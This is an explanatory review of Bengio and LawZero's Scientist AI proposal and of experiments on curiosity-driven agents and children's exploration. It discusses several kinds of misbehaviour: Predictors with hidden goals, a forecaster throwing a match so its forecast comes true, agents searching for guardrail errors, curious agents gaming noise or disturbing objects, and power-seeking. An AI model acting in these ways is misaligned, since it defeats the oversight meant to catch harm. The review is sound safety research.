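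Suppose a player forecasts the result of his own match, which is evenly balanced, and is scored with the logarithmic rule. If he honestly forecasts a 50% chance of winning, his penalty is 1 bit. If he forecasts defeat with 99% confidence and then throws the match, his penalty is about 0.01 bits. Because he can affect the result, a proper scoring rule that would reward a spectator only for honesty also rewards him for losing on purpose.

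LawZero's safeguard is consequence-invariance, the requirement that no training signal depend on a prediction's effects. The Predictor is scored on how well it fits a fixed set of past records, so influencing future events does not raise its score. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent violates this requirement because it is rewarded for predicting observations that it has itself made trivial to predict.

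The requirement rules out some ordinary business practices. A company that sold forecasts, for example, could not keep whichever version of the model had the best record with customers, because that would select for models whose forecasts came true for whatever reason. Under LawZero's rules, developers may add the results of past forecasts to the data for a later training run, but may not use them to choose between Predictors.

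The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, or the guardrail wouldn't work. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested having it predict events in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. Such forecasts could be badly wrong once people acted on them. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead forecasts what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, then does the same for other answers.

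Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if published. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate. The Scaffold's choice between them affects whether the bank fails, but it follows a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

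Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. For any swap of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. If the Predictor itself is symmetric under swapping up and down, it can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out many hidden targets but not all.

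An agent rewarded for information gain violates consequence-invariance by design, since its reward depends on what its actions lead it to observe. Suppose two theories of a new alloy fit all past data equally well, but one gives a bar a 90% chance of bending under a certain load and the other gives it 10%. The Predictor answers 50% and, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain, has no drive to find out which theory is right. An agent rewarded for information gain would expect to gain 0.53 bits by loading the bar. It therefore has a reason, which the Predictor lacks, to acquire a bar and a bigger laboratory.

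### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Even with these rules, training might accidentally produce a Predictor with hidden goals. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of some chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

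Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when Predictors are drawn at random, as they are before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the bands. The bound is useful only if R and C are small, and the paper argues informally that they are.

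The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages per user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning at Go by choosing moves at random.

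That number is tiny almost entirely because the paper assumes that mistakes are independent, an assumption it uses only for illustration. Neural networks often make many mistakes for the same reason. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that gentle, polite messages are harmless might misjudge most of the 10,000. If one Predictor in a thousand had that flaw, and the flaw was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

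The argument for a small C relies on consequence-invariance. If no signal rewards a Predictor for its effects, training gives no direct advantage to dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by coincidence, for example if they were easier for the training algorithm to reach. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

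Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C. With enough training the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe if the posterior is safe when combined with the guardrail. But this result covers only the end of training, and it also needs an assumption, because small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each added just under 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, and the effects simply accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold even though every answer stayed below a threshold of 0.01.

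The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover people using an honest Predictor to do harm, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also leaves out rigged training data, hostile queries and groups of Predictors that influence one another.

### A Predictor inside an agent

The safety case's most important exclusion is an agent that uses the Predictor to decide what to do. Such an agent is easy to build. A program lists possible actions, queries the Predictor for the probability that each would achieve the user's goal, and carries out the action with the highest probability. Even if all the Predictor's answers were honest, the agent could still seek power because power would help it achieve the goal.

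Companies mostly want agents, so this gap matters a lot. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had extended the design to agents with the same kind of guarantee. He would ask the predictor about a safety goal as well as the user's goal. The 2026 paper does not prove the guarantee for agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research.

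The guardrail may also be less reliable against an agent than against ordinary users. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that tried 50,000 different harmful actions would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one approved. The theorem concerns errors that coincide by accident, whereas this agent would be searching for them. Bengio said in his talk that designers will have to prevent agents from exploiting the guardrail this way, and that he had plans for doing so.

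*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises the broader objection that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. That seems too strong for a Predictor that only answers questions, but it is a reasonable worry about one that chooses actions.

### Whether the answers reveal what the model has learned

A model can learn something that its answers don't reveal, and researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Predictor might, for example, learn to report what a well-informed person would believe instead of what is true. The training data would do little to correct this error, because people chose the facts in it and a well-informed person would be right about nearly all of them.

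Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers will be right, although it may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out more. A guardrail can still work despite those "unknown" answers, because it can block any action that the Predictor doesn't confidently judge safe. Future harm is uncertain, so he would ask the Predictor whether the probability of harm lies in a specified range. That question has a definite answer, given the data and the starting beliefs.

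Bengio's guarantee allows confident errors on a small share of questions, and these could include the unusual proposals for which a guardrail matters most. When a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the risk that "X is true" could drift from its ordinary meaning. The 2026 paper proposes checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A Predictor that reported expert opinion rather than the truth might pass many of these checks, since expert opinion is fairly consistent too.

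A better reply from Bengio and colleagues is that a single fact can explain many different records. The roundness of the Earth accounts for satellite measurements, ships' logs and what astronomers say, so a Predictor that learns this fact can explain the data more simply than one that learns only who says what. This argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth but weaker for a company's secret intentions, because there may be little evidence of them except what people say.

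### Contested claims

LawZero sorts text into facts and claims, and it avoids needing an official list of truths by treating almost everything as a claim. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but they can agree that a particular person said it. Recording only that the person said it keeps the moral dispute out of the factual data. It also means that Scientist AI is not guaranteed to find the moral truth, and people must still decide which harms to forbid.

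The boundary between facts and claims is less clear in science. Bengio and colleagues reserve the factual form for measurements, program outputs and proofs, and treat published theories as claims. Yet LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although scientists drew that conclusion from many measurements. Someone has to decide whether such conclusions count as facts or claims, including in nutrition and economics, where the evidence is often weaker.

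Mistakes could be serious, because the Predictor treats anything in factual form as true. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking the data for suspicious entries and withholding more answers where the data may be unreliable. Another listener at Bengio's talk asked about attackers who plant falsehoods in the training text. Bengio replied that a doubtful statement would enter the data only as a record of where it appeared. That should work against most planted web pages, but not against a faked measurement that the sorting software accepts as fact.

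### Learning without experiments

Scientist AI learns from what others have recorded, which isn't enough to answer some questions. For example, patients who take a drug may recover more often because the drug works or because healthier patients choose it, and more records of the same kind may not show which. The accuracy argument assumes that the data will eventually contain enough information about causes and that the future obeys the same laws as the past.

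LawZero replies that the Predictor doesn't need to run experiments. Its probabilities show which experiments would be informative, and people or separate software can carry them out and add the results to the next dataset. In the alloy example, a scientist could see that loading the bar has an information gain of 0.53 bits and decide whether to do it. The information gain helps the scientist decide and is not a reward for the AI. Michael Cohen, who had argued that AI should leave exploration to people or other trusted parties, is a co-author of both the 2025 and 2026 papers.

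This process is slower because each round has to wait for new data and another training run. A laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to let software choose and run the experiments automatically, but that software would be an agent, which the theorem would not cover.

### Cost, timing and what exists so far

Wiblin told Bengio that some critics argue Scientist AI may arrive too late, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Bengio hoped for hundreds of millions with government help, but a full-scale version of Scientist AI would cost billions.

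Wiblin also asked why AI companies weren't investing in the idea if it would make models more capable, as Bengio believes. Bengio answered that they were preoccupied with short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work more likely to finish in time. A guardrail for existing agents could be useful sooner than a complete replacement for them, so LawZero plans to build the guardrail first.

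The 2026 paper contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments. It lists what the sorting software must do but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as under construction, with LawZero testing each component at increasing scale. LawZero has also published experiments on whether language models can detect noise in their own internal activity, an ability that might let a model recognise that it is in training, but those experiments do not test the Predictor.

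The cheapest test would be to retrain an existing language model on sorted data. Bengio and colleagues say that such experiments could give evidence that their approach is safer and reasons more accurately. But their design starts from a randomly initialized network, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up human goals. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training would not apply to a model like that.

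## Experiments with curious agents in games and simulated worlds

Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal, but researchers have built and tested curious agents for decades. Most of the recent tests use video games and simulated mazes, where an agent can make millions of mistakes with little consequence. These tests provide the best evidence on how agents game a curiosity reward, and some evidence on how they behave near danger.

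### Playing for surprise alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on surprise alone, without using the game's score, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One network reduced each screen to a short list of features. The agent predicted the next screen's features from the current ones and its chosen action, and its reward was the squared error of that prediction.

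The researchers tried several kinds of features. Some came from a network with random weights. Others came from a network trained to infer which action the agent had taken between two screens, so they tended to capture things the agent could control. Agents with random features outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games, and agents with features from the trained network did so in 75%. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

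Random play is a low standard, and games suit the method because designers lead players from familiar things to new ones and usually award points along the way. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick that disappears makes the pattern less familiar, while losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded only for surprise therefore learns to hit bricks and avoid losing. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. A chatbot's tasks have not been designed so that the most surprising action is usually the useful one.

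### The noisy TV in practice

The same researchers built the noisy TV to test whether it would trap an agent, as the theory predicted. They placed a single reward in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. Agents that also received a surprise reward usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

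*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) measured the distraction. Its agent explored five rooms for 400 steps at a time. One room contained a stationary object, and another contained an object that jumped to a random square at every step. An agent trained on prediction error had the jumping object in view for 158 steps on average and the stationary one for 0.1. An agent that moved at random saw the jumping object for 25 steps and the stationary one for 14, so rewarding prediction error made the agent far worse at finding the stationary object, the only one it could learn about. Aslanides's simulated entropy-seekers had also settled on a noisy tile, but this agent was a neural network that learned from what it saw.

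### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, most of the same researchers proposed a remedy. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. They start with a "target" network, give it random weights and never train it. It turns any screen into a list of numbers, which mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. They then train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's numbers on the screens the agent has visited. The reward is the predictor's remaining error:

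reward = ‖predictor(screen) − target(screen)‖²

The predictor's error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty. The prediction involves no randomness because the agent no longer has to guess which screen comes next.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player may need hundreds of correct steps to get from one reward to the next. Agents trained on both the score and this novelty reward averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without the novelty reward averaged 2,497, and human players averaged 4,753. When the researchers instead rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, the average was 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent standing in a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent rewarded for prediction errors went back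 and forth between the two rooms, because this randomness had the same effect as a noisy TV. Random network distillation gives almost no reward for this, because both rooms soon become familiar.

Random network distillation should resist randomness that only reshuffles familiar sights. A television with ten channels would stop being interesting once the agent had seen each one often enough, even if the order stayed random. A screen of static could remain interesting because every picture is new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gave agents an action that replaced their observations with random numbers, and random network distillation lost more than a third of its coverage of the environment.

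The method also rewards short-term discoveries more than long-term plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. It rarely did, because opening the nearest door earns an immediate reward. A scientist who always ran the quickest experiment would similarly miss discoveries that take longer planning.

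### Telling learnable novelty from noise

Azar and colleagues tried to reward only observations that help the agent predict something later. Their agent, NDIGO, makes two predictions of the same future observation, one using everything it has seen and one leaving out its latest observation:

reward = error without the latest observation − error with it

Suppose an object could be on any of 32 squares. Before the agent has seen it, predicting its position has an expected error of 5 bits. If the object never moves, one glimpse reduces the error to 0, and the agent earns a reward of 5 bits. If the object jumps to a random square at every step, the error is 5 bits with or without the glimpse, so the agent earns no reward. In the five-room test, the version of the agent that predicted four steps ahead had the stationary object in view for 300 steps and the jumping one for 1.4.

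An object that wanders one square at a time is harder to ignore, because seeing it now helps predict where it will be next. In open space, an agent predicting one step ahead has an expected error of 2 bits if it sees the object now and 3 bits if it last saw it one step ago. Each new look therefore earns 1 bit, indefinitely. When the agent predicts four steps ahead, the errors are about 4.1 and 4.4 bits, so a look earns only about 0.3 bits. Azar and colleagues found the same pattern. Versions that predicted one or two steps ahead watched a wandering object for more than 350 of 400 steps and almost never saw the stationary one, while the four-step version did the reverse.

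Looking further ahead did not always help. In a longer maze with a jumping object in the first room, the one- and two-step versions reached the last room in 68% and 82% of episodes, respectively, while the five- and ten-step versions never reached it. A designer therefore has to match how far ahead the agent looks to the world's noise and distances, which is hard when nobody has explored that world yet.

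The last room contained an object that jumped to a new position whenever the agent pushed it. One agent hurried past a stationary object to get there, chased the movable one until that object got stuck in a corner, and then went back for the one it had missed. Any reward that counts the current state of the world as unknown has this loophole, because the agent can create new information to discover by disturbing things.

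Hou and colleagues returned to rewarding learning progress. One of their networks predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is how much the error has fallen. They compared this with other rewards in MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The noisy version added a control that froze the car and produced random observations.

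| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but without noise it explored less than two of the other methods did. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also well within the variation between runs, and there were only five runs. One of the methods that had done well at Atari in 2018 lost the most. Filtering out whatever the agent can't control doesn't help when the agent switches on the noise.

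Azar and colleagues' test of an earlier version of learning progress shows that resisting noise is not enough. The reward compared the current predictor with a slightly older copy. The agent did not fixate on the jumping object, but it saw the stationary one for only 27 steps, not clearly better than moving at random. Hou and colleagues' second network is meant to give a steadier signal. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is at least proportional to information gain and is zero when nothing has been learned. This result is weaker than they suggest, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means more learning.

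### Which reward suits which world

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in randomly generated worlds: surprise, information gain, empowerment, novelty (a reward for visiting rarely seen places), a mixture of surprise and varied behaviour, and a reward for reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere. Most of the worlds had 100 locations, and the agents started without a map. The researchers measured how quickly each agent found every location, how accurate its map became and how evenly it spread its visits.

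| Kind of world | What worked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rooms and corridors | Novelty, surprise and information gain found new places about equally fast |
| A room that is easy to enter and hard to leave | Novelty did best, because surprise and information gain made agents try every action and fall back in |
| A hub with many exits | Surprise and information gain produced better maps, because novelty made agents avoid returning to the hub |
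| A room where actions have partly random results | Novelty gave the most even coverage, while agents seeking surprise stayed in the random room |
| All of these together | Surprise and information gain produced the best maps |

Across 135 further kinds of world, information gain was the best single reward for finding places and mapping them, and novelty was the best for covering the world evenly. An equal mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures. Once an agent rewarded for information gain had learned its world, its reward fell to almost nothing and it behaved nearly at random. An AI with no other goal might also behave this way after finishing its research.

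Agents rewarded for empowerment did badly everywhere. Without a map, such an agent can't predict what its actions will do in an unfamiliar place, so it estimates that it has little control there and stays put. When the researchers gave it an accurate map, it went to the hub, where it had the most options. The poor results are reassuring only about a weak and ignorant agent, because a capable AI would start with a good map.

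These agents had simple models and limited foresight, but Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that some of the agents' mistakes come from the rewards themselves and would persist even with better planning. They describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on, and it shows digits and colours according to a random rule that the agent already knows.

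A perfect surprise-seeker chooses play because the display never becomes predictable, and a perfect empowerment-seeker chooses it because the buttons control the digits. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also chooses play if it has at least 64 steps. The agent hears the alarm in both modes, but waiting can't replace the inspection, because the alarm could still ring after a thousand silent steps. Some ways of rewarding changes in belief can also favour poorer evidence. Rewarding total information gain avoids this if there are finitely many possible worlds and later gains count as much as early ones.

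### Lava, ice and skulls

In most of these worlds, the worst an agent can do is waste time. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) added fatal lava and slippery ice to a small grid. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how slippery it was, and slid into the lava. An agent can learn how solid floor behaves in a step or two, but it needs many attempts to estimate the odds of slipping on ice. Even a reward that ignores pure noise can therefore keep an agent in a dangerous place for a long time.

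The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting place. An agent given both rewards did better than an agent given either one alone. It explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the ice, so it discovered more places per death. The benefit of combining them was smaller for a more advanced agent that had to learn its own model of the world from images.

In the grid, the agent could avoid the ice only by walking around it. In other settings, the empowerment part of its reward could favour shutting out unpredictable people, as in the example of the switch and the locked door.

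Agents trained with random network distillation showed a milder attraction to danger. Once an agent had collected the points it knew how to get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often began jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen fewer of them. They had also chosen to let the novelty reward continue after a death, as for a player who attempts a difficult jump to reach a secret room and, if she fails, loses only the time it takes to get back. This choice improved exploration, but it also gave the agent less reason to avoid dying.

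These results illustrate, on a small scale, the theorem that an agent that tries everything will be destroyed or incapacitated. The agents were far from ideal explorers, but they still returned to things that could kill them.

Prediction error can also make an agent more cautious. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving system that does not use curiosity as a reward. When its predictions are poor, it lowers the level of risk at which a safety intervention takes over:

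threshold = maximum − ρ × (maximum − minimum)

Here ρ rises with recent prediction error. If the maximum threshold is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.2, the system would allow a risk score of up to 0.8 on a familiar road (ρ = 0) but would intervene at 0.2 in a very unfamiliar situation (ρ = 1). High prediction error on ice would attract an agent rewarded for surprise, but in this system it lowers the level of risk allowed. People still have to define the risk, so the protection comes from human judgement about harm.

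### Robots that knocked things over

Unrequested experiments can also be harmless and useful. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Each robot had two wheels and an arm, and received commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands, and the robots trained on only 60 of them. They earned reward for obeying, for varied movement and for observations that changed their internal model of the world.

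Robots trained with a curiosity reward eventually carried out 85% of the commands they had never trained on, compared with 41% for robots trained without it. With twice as much training, the robots without the reward reached 81%. So the curiosity reward made learning faster but was not essential.

Halfway through training, the curious robots began to knock objects over. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* quotes Tinker as saying that "nothing about any of the tasks requires knocking over objects". Some of the commands did involve pushing, though, so this behavior was close to what the robots were learning to do. By the end of training, they carried out commands quickly and accurately and had mostly stopped playing.

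The robots' exploration was harmless because the objects were simulated and belonged to nobody. The robots also heard a tutor name whatever goal they had just achieved, even if it was the wrong one. In the most curious version, they earned reward for unexpected remarks from the tutor as well as for unexpected sights. The tutor was a program that always reported the truth and couldn't be upset, but a chatbot with a similar reward might provoke its users to get informative reactions.

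### What a game leaves out

The agents in Montezuma's Revenge typically trained on almost two billion frames from 128 copies of the game running at once. An agent could die thousands of times and start again. In the 2018 study of surprise, agents learned to avoid dying, but only because death returned them to an opening they had seen too often to find surprising. An agent that seeks only surprise has no reason to avoid a fatal mistake that would be new to it, and outside a game it may not get a second attempt.

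*Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a proposal for research on curious agents, argues that capable agents need to learn in physical reality, "not in a computer sandbox". It also predicts that curiosity will create pressure for greater capability, because an agent may learn more by sensing more, doing more and delegating more. An agent in one of these grid games can't buy a larger laboratory, hire an assistant or copy itself to another computer, so its failure to seek power is very weak evidence against that prediction.

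The games also contain nobody to harm, deceive or flatter. In one of Burda and colleagues' tests, curious agents controlled both paddles in the tennis game Pong. They kept the ball in play for longer and longer, until the rallies broke the software running the game. Both agents were rewarded for the same thing, whereas a human opponent would have wanted to win. A more useful test would include a character who knows things the agent doesn't and who suffers if the agent pesters, tricks or injures them. Researchers could then measure how much harm a curious agent does to get information.

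## Experiments with children

Unlike agents in games, children explore from birth among people they can please or hurt. Designers of curiosity-driven machines often cite children as proof that curiosity works, because babies learn how objects and tools behave without a score to maximise. But children also want praise and copy what they see, and adults keep dangerous things out of their reach, so it is hard to tell whether curiosity alone would be enough.

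### The child as scientist

Many developmental psychologists think that children learn roughly as scientists do, by forming theories about how things work, testing them in play and revising them when the results don't fit. Testing used to be the weak point in this comparison. *Where science starts* (Cook, Goodman and Schulz, 2011) notes that education researchers had found students to be poor at designing controlled experiments. If younger children play more or less at random, it isn't obvious how they learn so much from it.

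In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave 64 preschoolers, whose average age was nearly five, a red box with two levers. Pressing the levers made a duck and a puppet pop up. With a quarter of the children, the experimenter and the child always pressed both levers together, so the child couldn't tell which lever moved which toy. The other children also saw each lever work separately. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box, told the child to play, and walked out of sight for a minute.

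Children usually prefer a new toy, and most of those who had seen the levers work separately reached for the yellow box first. Those who had only seen the levers pressed together spent longer with the old red box. Of these 16 children, 12 pressed each lever separately at some point, which was enough to show what each lever did. But a child who plays with two levers for a minute may well press each separately by accident.

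Cook and colleagues designed a test that children were less likely to pass by accident. Their machine lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some of the 60 preschoolers saw all four sample beads work, while the others saw only two of the four work. Each child then received two new pairs of beads, one that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together, and saw that both pairs worked. The informative experiment was to separate the first pair and try each bead alone. Only 1 of the 20 children who had seen every sample bead work did this, compared with 19 of the 40 who had seen some fail. All the groups tried about four kinds of action on average, so more varied play does not explain the difference.

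Expected information gain predicts this difference. Suppose a child thinks that any new bead has a 50% chance of working. Once the pair has worked, three possibilities are equally likely: only the left bead works, only the right one does, or both do. Putting the pair back on the machine would teach the child nothing, but trying the left bead alone would provide an expected 0.92 bits of information, approximately. If the child instead thinks that any bead has a 95% chance of working, the same test would provide about 0.28 bits.

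In a second experiment, 40 other children received only the glued pair. Of the 20 who had seen some sample beads fail, 9 turned the pair on end so that only one bead at a time touched the machine, compared with 1 of 20 in the other group. No adult had shown them this trick, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until a few children did it in a pilot study.

In both experiments, more than half of the uncertain children never ran the test, so this is a tendency, not a method children use reliably. The children were also wrong about how the machine worked, because the experimenter controlled it with a hidden switch. Their experiments were sensible but couldn't protect them from being misled by an adult who was arranging the results.

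### Toys that break the rules

Infants seem to do something similar before they can talk. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments. In one of these, some infants saw a toy apparently roll through a solid wall, and others saw a toy pushed off a ledge apparently hover in mid-air. When the experimenter offered them that toy and a new one, they preferred the one they had just seen. They tended to bang the toy if it had seemed to pass through the wall and to drop it if it had seemed to hover. In another experiment, infants showed signs of learning what sound a toy made only if that toy had just done something seemingly impossible.

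Stahl told Smithsonian Magazine that the infants were testing hypotheses. They might also have been trying to make the strange event happen again, or the surprise might simply have excited them. The study also had only ten infants for each type of event.

In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) set out to rule out excitement alone as the reason for infants' interest in the toy. They repeated the wall trick with 46 infants. Those who saw the toy pass through the wall explored it for 3.8 seconds longer than a new toy, out of 30 seconds of play, while those who saw the wall stop it showed no preference. For two more groups of 20 infants, the experimenter performed the trick and then turned the wall around to reveal a large hole. These infants didn't prefer the toy.

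A reward for surprise can't easily explain this result. The toy was equally unexpected on the far side of the wall whether or not the infants later saw a hole, and all the groups that saw the trick looked at the outcome for about the same time. The hole changed only how much was left to find out, which fits a reward for information gain or learning progress much better. The hole might have distracted the infants instead of satisfying them, and the result in the second group was only marginally significant. But the infants who looked longest at the hole later ignored the toy most, and looking at a solid wall had no such effect.

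What surprises a child also depends on what the child already believes. In *How is children's exploratory play influenced by evidence conflicting with their theory?* (Van Schijndel and Raijmakers, 2010), six- and seven-year-olds played more with a balance toy when it contradicted their own theory of balance.

### Whether children are immune to noise

BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children’s learning* says that human children "don’t get stuck" on the noisy TV problem because they prefer things of intermediate complexity, which are hard to predict but still learnable.

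*The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) measured this preference in 72 infants aged seven and eight months. In the first of two experiments, 42 infants watched a cartoon box open and close, sometimes revealing a toy. The researchers used a statistical model of an ideal observer to calculate how surprising each event was, in bits, given the events before it. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%. The effect was small in this experiment and larger in the second, which used three boxes.

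This is weaker evidence of immunity than it seems, because the toy appeared at random in the first experiment. If it appeared half the time, an infant who had worked this out would have nothing left to learn, but every opening would still carry 1 bit of surprise, close to the amount that infants liked best. So the infants may have preferred mild noise to strong noise. The displays also lasted at most a minute, and Kidd and colleagues discarded the few trials in which an infant watched to the end, which would have included any trial where the infant was truly stuck.

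Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, offered people a random machine directly. They told 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults that an "elf boss" wanted them to make stars. Participants watched three machines on a screen, each with a small, a medium and a large slot. A star placed in any slot came out as a different star. The first machine always produced stars of one size, the second produced stars that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced stars of random sizes.

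A person choosing among the three slots has log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of empowerment over the second machine and none over the other two. Each star from the random machine provides about 1.6 bits of surprise. The first machine provides no surprise once its behaviour is familiar.

Most adults, and many of the children, used the second machine when they had to make something. Yiu and colleagues added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. The correct slot was on the second machine, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose it. Participants also applied the pattern to hats of different sizes, and then to light bulbs of different brightness. Finally, the researchers asked participants which machine they would keep if they had to work at making new things, and which they would keep to play with.

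| Machine | Children, for work | Children, for play | Adults, for work | Adults, for play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot determines size | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Always the same size | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random size | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Both age groups chose the random machine more often when choosing for play. This counts against the claim that random things don't interest children, but it doesn't show that children prefer randomness, because their choices for play were spread so evenly that they could have been due to chance. Most adults still chose the machine they could control. Nobody went on to play with the machine they had chosen, so the study can't show how soon a child would have tired of the random one.

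A curious child also had a decent reason to choose the random machine. She had seen it produce only nine stars, and nobody had told her that the sizes were random, so for all she knew there was still a pattern to discover. A better test would leave children alone with the machine for an hour and record when they gave up on it.

Yiu and colleagues' second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, combined controllable and random variation in each machine. One machine let people control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 72.73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the goal was to make things brighter, 71.21% of children and 88.33% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

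So most children can ignore irrelevant noise when they have a goal. But someone who picks the size machine to make bigger things needs only to understand the machines, not to enjoy control. The question about play better shows what people find rewarding in itself, and the preference for control was weaker on that question.

Some of the older infant studies that Yiu and colleagues review are more convincing on this point. In the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, and infants as young as three months learned to move the mobile by kicking. In similar experiments, infants kept operating a mobile or a set of lights but only glanced briefly to check the effect. They smiled and cooed when their actions controlled the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

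Yiu and colleagues argue that gaining an accurate causal model necessarily increases a person's empowerment, but their own random machine is a counterexample. A child who thinks the machine's sizes follow a pattern, and then discovers that they don't, gains a more accurate model but no more control.

### Adults, children and AI agents in Crafter

Star machines offer few choices, so *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight off attackers. The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over. They explained the controls but mentioned no goal or score, and let each person play for up to 20 minutes.

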